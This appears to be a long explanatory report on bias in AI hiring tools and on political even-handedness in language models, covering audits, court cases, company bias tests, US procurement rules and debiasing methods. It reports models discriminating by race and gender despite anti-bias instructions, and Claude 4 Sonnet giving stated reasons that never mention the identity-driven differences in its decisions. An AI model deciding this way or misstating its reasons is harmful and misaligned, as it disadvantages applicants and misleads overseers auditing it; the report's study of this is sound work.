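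Surveys of hiring don't show how often models set schedules or pay, or dismiss people. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes a case involving older software that allocates shifts, in which the labour court in Bologna, Italy, ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo. The court found that Deliveroo's algorithm discriminated indirectly because it didn't account for workers' reasons for cancelling or missing shifts, such as illness.

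Some experiments give a model wider authority. In Anthropic's 2025 Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and asked human helpers to restock the shelves. The shop lost money. The experiment tested whether a model could run a business and did not examine how fairly it would treat employees.

### The same screener at every employer

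Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and their screeners make mistakes independently. A qualified person who applies to all ten has about a one in ten million chance (0.2¹⁰) of being rejected by every one. If all ten employers use the same screener, and it always gives the same person the same answer, the chance is 20%.

Both arrangements produce an average of two wrongful rejections per qualified applicant. With independent screeners, about 89% of these applicants are rejected at least once, but almost all get several interviews. With ten copies, 80% are never rejected and the other 20% are rejected all ten times.

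Real employers fall between these extremes. Managers at different companies share some prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent. Employers that use the same language model give it different job descriptions and instructions, so its answers will vary.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for this effect in pymetrics' records of about 3.4 million applicants from 2018 to 2022. The company trained each model using the game results of at least 50 current employees as examples of success. These were not language models. There were 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model, and different models still used mostly the same games. The company also reused a person's results for up to 330 days, so one poor session could count against someone at several companies.

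The models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3% would have been rejected from all four (0.418⁴), although the exact figure depends on which positions people applied to. Of those who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, also more than chance would predict.

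Part of this excess may arise because some applicants are weaker than others, and even employers that don't share a vendor would tend to reject the same weak ones. As a comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which the pattern of rejections at 108 companies matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so the comparison leaves out the differences in ability that would make unconnected employers agree about real applicants.

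The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people apply to a limited range of jobs. When the researchers simulated applications to the kinds of positions each person might plausibly try, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

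Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who don't get one. Suppose two companies each hire one of three candidates, and both rank Ana first, Ben second and Carl third. The first company hires Ana, the second hires Ben, and Carl gets no job. If the companies ranked the candidates differently, one of the three would still get no job. This doesn't show up in the example of the ten screeners, which counts rejections rather than jobs. When a model wrongly rejects someone, the employer usually hires somebody else.

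Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude a whole group, such as one race. If each algorithm ranked some group last, using only one would shut that group out of the scarce jobs, while a mixture might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a single one can't exclude an entire group, though a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings.

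They do accept another objection, that several equally good algorithms make better use of information than one, because their errors partly cancel out and because some employers will try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. Combining the algorithms into a single system could recover this advantage, but they are unsure whether that is practical.

Their argument is more convincing about how many people go without work than about which people do. If many employers used the same model for years, it could rank the same people last every time they looked for a job, while varied screeners would spread the rejections across more people. Repeated rejection could leave the same people unemployed for a long time, which drains savings and harms health.

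### Biased managers and testable models

An employer that gives up a biased model usually has to rely on managers with biases of their own. Kline and colleagues found that large American employers favoured white applicants. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested had smaller racial gaps, in the opposite direction. Managers' judgement does not necessarily improve selection. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a study of 15 service-sector companies in which managers who seemed to overrule a job test more often than others made worse hires on average. This is a correlation, and those managers may have had fewer good applicants to choose from.

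A model is also much easier to test than a manager. A recruiter asked to judge the same person twice under different names would notice, but a researcher can repeat this test on a model thousands of times. The simulation with 939 applicants required more than 450,000 judgements, far too many to ask of recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm. Correcting a shared model changes the decisions of every employer that uses it, without the need to retrain thousands of managers.

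But a test can miss bias if it pools decisions from many positions. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 warning level. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. In about 10.6% of the positions they could test, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications.

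Pooling results can hide such differences because they offset one another. Suppose a model recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. If equal numbers of men and women apply and are recommended, their overall selection rates are the same, even though the model discriminates completely in both jobs.

The race figures cover only the applicants who stated their race, about 40% of them all. They also do not show whether the games measured anything relevant to the jobs, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate a model but does not prove that the model treated equally able people differently.

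### Whether human review catches the bias

Many employers keep a person in the process as a safeguard. Wilson and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested how well this works by having 528 people in the United States screen résumés with a simulated AI. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

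The researchers set the AI's bias themselves. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. With severe bias, the AI recommended only one side. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
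|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and corrected only about a tenth of severe bias. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted their choices toward them. In the press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases*, the University of Washington (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. The paper's evidence for this is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

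The design made it easy to defer to the AI. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following a recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. Participants also came from an online panel, not from personnel departments. The experiment shows that reviewers may fail to correct bias between equal candidates, the kind that paired-résumé audits detect, but not that they would accept a clearly weaker candidate because a model recommended one.

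In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In 2023, each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of two prediction models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" model used neither characteristic. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

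Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Neither influenced them strongly, since they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two steps apart. The advice still changed which gender they favoured. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model.

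The fair model did not reduce nationality bias. Germans tended to say beforehand that they preferred German applicants, and Italians that they preferred Italian ones. Removing nationality from a model therefore doesn't stop it from affecting the decision if the reviewer still sees it. Judged by earnings, the experiment's own measure, most reviewers would have done better by always following the model they had.

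Kaya and Bogers found better results at Jobindex. They compared women's chances of appearing on a list with men's, relative to their numbers in the CV database, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations, 0.81 for the people recruiters contacted when they skipped the recommendations, and 0.85 for the people they contacted when they looked at the recommendations before searching for more candidates.

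Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the last two figures come from different vacancies and the difference may reflect the kinds of job involved. A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the software's top recommendations scored 0.71 and the people the recruiters contacted scored 0.85, so the recruiters made the selection more balanced, although women remained under-represented. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in showing that its recruiters add value.

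Those recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and ran their own searches rather than just approving a list, and they could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that human review is a weak safeguard unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. An accurate model may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experimental result, which its author called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI.

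### Who answers for the decision

When one company's software screens applicants for many employers, a rejected applicant could sue the employers one by one or sue the software company. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of the second approach. Workday sells software that large employers use to process applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes of his applying. Other applicants have joined the case, which includes claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

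Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications. Even if that is true, the software could still discriminate indirectly. One plaintiff alleges that it uses employment gaps as a sign of disability, and an employer might consider such gaps relevant to qualifications.

The court has let much of the case proceed:

- In 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action on a preliminary basis. People of Color in Tech (2026) quotes the order's reason, that applicants "were allegedly required to compete on unequal footing". According to Sellers, court filings put the number of applications rejected through Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion. This counts all rejections, not just ones that anyone disputes.
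- In March 2026, HR Dive reports, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees. She dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but let the plaintiffs amend them.
- On 22 June 2026, she allowed the amended California claims, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran its screening tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed the disability claim about employment gaps, but dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds.
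- On 6 July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that, on a motion to dismiss, a court considers whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if everything they allege were true. The court has not yet had to decide whether the allegations are true.

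The case also shows how hard it can be for applicants to get evidence about a system that its owner can easily test. In May 2026, the plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge refused because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. A rejected applicant can ask a manager to explain a decision under oath, but the useful evidence about a model is how it treats thousands of other people, and the applicant may have no access to that.

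An employer can still be liable when the software company is sued. Sellers reports that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission holds employers responsible for bias in tools they buy. Many legal claims about algorithms rely on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful if it puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if no one intended to discriminate. President Trump challenged this rule in a 2025 executive order, and Bommasani and colleagues consider the order's effect on employment law unclear.

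New York City tries to catch bias earlier through Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and requires bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that the law's effect has been limited because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it covers their tools. The city's guidance also lets a vendor combine data from several employers for an audit, which could hide the differences between positions that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics. The required ratios compare sexes and racial or ethnic groups, so a tool that marked down applicants for their nationality or politics could still pass.

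The European Union's AI Act classifies systems used for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, which brings duties such as assessment, monitoring and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so that date may no longer hold. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing.

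These rules give employers a reason to add a human reviewer, but it is hard to establish whether the reviewer exercised any judgement. A manager who approves every recommendation may have agreed with each one or may not have read them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving undue influence requires some idea of what the reviewer would have decided without the machine's recommendation, and people disagree about what a fair result in hiring would be. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the machine.

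## Attempts to make answers and decisions even-handed

Developers and governments have tried to make models politically neutral, but some researchers doubt that a neutral model is possible. Buyl and colleagues draw on the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who argued that the idea of ideological neutrality is ill-posed and can even do harm. On this view, what counts as neutral depends on a culture and its politics. Single-payer health care, for example, is left-wing in the United States but ordinary in Sweden. A developer that trains a model toward the middle has still chosen a position, and users who believe the model is neutral have less reason to question it.

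Buyl and colleagues find more promise in the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's idea of democracy as open competition between rival views. In their proposal, people would choose a model partly by its political stance, as they already do by price and accuracy. Regulators would require developers to disclose the design choices that affect a model's stance and stop a few companies from dominating the market. If one model writes much of a country's text, its slant could shift the range of opinion there.

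Even-handedness is a useful standard because it can be checked without finding a neutral standpoint. Suppose one user asks for an essay defending Democratic health policy and another asks for the same essay about Republican policy. If the model gives the first user three detailed paragraphs and the second a few bullet points, it has treated them unequally, wherever the political centre lies. Researchers can run thousands of such pairs and publish them for others to repeat. Anthropic concedes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias, but it can still run this test.

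The two positions conflict when the facts favour one side. Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. If one user asks for evidence that they did and another asks for evidence that they did not, an honest model can give the first user much more. A grader that requires equally strong evidence for both would mark the model as biased. Supporters of even-handedness therefore exempt settled questions. Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist. The critics can fairly call the choice of which questions to exempt a political decision, since officials in Beijing would draw up a different list from Anthropic's.

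The example is also a problem for people who want a diversity of models. A Chinese model that denies the killings and an American one that describes them would make the market more diverse, but anyone who used only the first would be misinformed. Buyl and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate requirement, so they can support diversity without welcoming this kind. Both sides of the debate therefore have to separate facts from values. They disagree about whether a model should treat competing views alike on questions of value or openly favour one.

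### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic trains Claude toward even-handedness by rewarding answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. The system prompt on Claude's website and apps adds similar instructions.

To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing sides. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

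- **Even-handedness:** whether both replies were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledged the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined the request.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A score of 94% means that about 80 of the 1,350 pairs failed. The score does not show whether those failures mostly favoured one party.

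The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. Businesses that build products on Claude can also configure it to reflect their own views, so Claude's score may not apply to an employer's hiring tool built on it.

Anthropic checked whether using its own model as the grader affected the results. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. But the two models could agree because they share a slant. They disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

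OpenAI tests something different. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One charged question about immigration calls border enforcement racist, and its counterpart describes the country as being invaded. GPT-5, working as a grader, looks for five faults in each reply:

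- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

Each reply gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfectly objective. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote did not score 0. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

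OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. That total includes non-political replies. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, up to a tenth of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

A model could do well on one company's test and badly on the other's. Anthropic often asks for a one-sided essay and compares it with the essay for the other side, while OpenAI mostly checks whether a model stays balanced when the user's question is slanted. Neither test covers long conversations, and OpenAI left out answers that draw on web search.

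Both tests also concentrate on American politics. OpenAI began with American English and reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere, but gives no scores for other languages. Anthropic did not assess politics outside the United States. Osmonbekov compares Claude's 94% score with the Oversight Board's finding that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote protest flyers against Trump but refused to do so against Xi.

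Newer models show the same limitation. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% for even-handedness, but Waight and colleagues found that it still gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike and yet describe the Chinese government differently depending on the language.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

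President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan, and that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

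The ban on intentional bias does not cover much of the bias researchers have found. If a model's answers in Chinese favour the Chinese government because its training text contained a lot of state media, the developer did not encode that bias intentionally. The truth-seeking principle would cover false answers, but not a selection of true statements that favours one side.

The budget office's guidance, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, relies mainly on disclosure. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model's development and testing, help for users and a way to report biased output. They may also ask for system prompts, results of tests with paired political prompts, and changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. An agency that asks about those changes could learn how Chinese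 regulation affected a model. The guidance sets no standard test or pass mark, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Officials have struggled to turn the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, first proposed that contractors make commercial efforts to ensure compliance. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* notes that the June 2026 draft required contractors to ensure compliance, without the qualifier about commercial efforts. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually.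 But the government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

That clause took effect on 19 October 2026. A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates that keep the original principles, and in its memo it described compliance with them as mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

China's rules, unlike these, apply to every chatbot offered to the public and require it to uphold "core socialist values". An American company can sell a partisan chatbot to anyone except the federal government, and no agency has to approve its political answers before release. The American order also does not prescribe answers to particular questions.

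But the order is not itself neutral about ideology, because it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts models, and defines it to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that reported the findings of Kline and colleagues' résumé experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, would satisfy the first principle, but a cautious vendor might worry that it violated the second. Buyl and colleagues warned that rules requiring neutrality are open to this kind of political abuse, though the order's disclosure requirements resemble what they recommend.

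### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

The order's definition also includes discrimination by race or sex, so it could apply to decisions as well as answers. An employer's easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that this instruction worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether it still worked when the task was closer to real hiring.

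Researchers gave eight models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity. Two of the four explicitly told the model not to favour disadvantaged groups.

In the simple version of the task, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and text from its public careers page. With Meta's page, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates grew from about 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

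Across the realistic tests, the gaps reached 12 points, and 15 points with some individual instructions. They always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps were about as large without the passages about diversity on Meta's page, which the researchers had suspected of causing them. Text from General Motors and Palantir produced the same pattern.

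Part of the difference may come from how many candidates were borderline. In the simple task, the four open-weight models advanced 86% to 95% of candidates, so few decisions were close enough for a name to change the outcome. With realistic context, they advanced 40% to 83%. The reported averages all include an anti-bias instruction, so they do not measure how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced the bias somewhat but still left a large one.

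Asking three commercial models to write a short explanation before deciding removed the racial gap in their decisions, but the gap returned when researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions about 63 résumés depending on the candidate's identity, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her government IT skills would transfer to a technology company. The model rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

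### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations separately for texts about White people and texts about Black people, then subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the difference to get a direction, *u*, along which the activations differ by race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

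They then edited each activation *v* while the model was reading a résumé:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, the midpoint is 4, and the edit sets every activation's position along the direction to 4 and changes nothing else. In early trials, setting the position to zero instead of *b* left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

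The researchers tested the edit on four open-weight models, with directions taken from a separate set of machine-written scenarios. Gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. To measure the cost, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and compared how many candidates each model advanced:

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Candidates advanced in realistic test, before → after |
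|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss in general ability was negligible for two models and noticeable for Gemma 3 12B, at 3.7 points. The share of candidates that Gemma advanced also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but this increase looks too large for that explanation. Raising the acceptance rate of half the candidates by 12 points to match the other half raises the average by only 6. Closing both a racial gap and a gender gap of that size would raise it by about 12. The edit probably also made the model more lenient, so an employer would need to recheck its interview threshold.

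In the simple task, where there was little bias to remove, the share of candidates advanced changed by at most 1.8 points.

An employer needs access to a model's internal numbers to make this edit, which companies that rent GPT or Claude over the internet do not have, although the developers do. The researchers also treated race as Black or White and gender as male or female. The anti-bias instructions mentioned political orientation, but the experiment did not test whether models favoured candidates of one party. It also does not show whether a similar edit would work for nationality.

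### Removing names from applications

Removing names takes less effort and works with any model. Two applications that differ only in the name become identical, so the name can no longer affect the decision. But an audit that changes only names would then find no gap, no matter how much bias remained.

Even without a name, a résumé can suggest an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse. Across this test and another of selective hiring with named applicants, the largest racial gap among the open-weight models was 7.6 points, despite the anti-bias instructions.

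Race is the more likely explanation for the gap, although a college's name may also suggest prestige or a particular kind of education. The internal edit, which the researchers had built from other texts about race, greatly reduced the gap here too.

Keita and colleagues also cite earlier research in which awards related to disability lowered GPT-4's ranking of a résumé, and text in African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. In their own study of pay, the wording of a résumé affected salary estimates separately from the name, so removing names would have closed only part of the gap between the estimates for men and women.

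An employer could remove more than the name, but many revealing details are also qualifications. Memberships and languages can matter for a job, and a degree usually does. The problem is worse for foreign applicants, because a university in Tehran or a career at Chinese companies suggests their nationality and is also most of the evidence of their ability.

### Remedies tested on both answers and decisions

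Researchers have used instructions to try to reduce bias in both political answers and decisions, but in separate studies with different models. Asking for an unbiased answer barely changed which country's account of a historical event models preferred. Telling Qwen to be neutral reduced its preference for China in invented conflicts but did not remove it. In hiring, an instruction that worked in one version of the task failed in another.

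Editing a model's internal activity has also worked on both kinds of task. Pradhan and colleagues used it to reverse two models' advice on questions with no correct answer, including policy questions, but they did so to study the cause of the slant, not to remove it. Nobody has checked whether one edit makes a model fairer in both its political answers and its hiring decisions.

The clearest test of one remedy's effect on both answers and decisions concerned gender stereotypes about money rather than political bias. Retraining removed most of the stereotypes from three models' answers but hardly changed their income predictions.

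Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 and the companies' own even-handedness tests covered only models' answers, not their decisions. Anthropic says it began training on political character traits in early 2024, more than a year before it released Claude 4 Sonnet. In the hiring test where Claude 4 Sonnet explained its decisions, it still selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher than White and male candidates with the same résumés.
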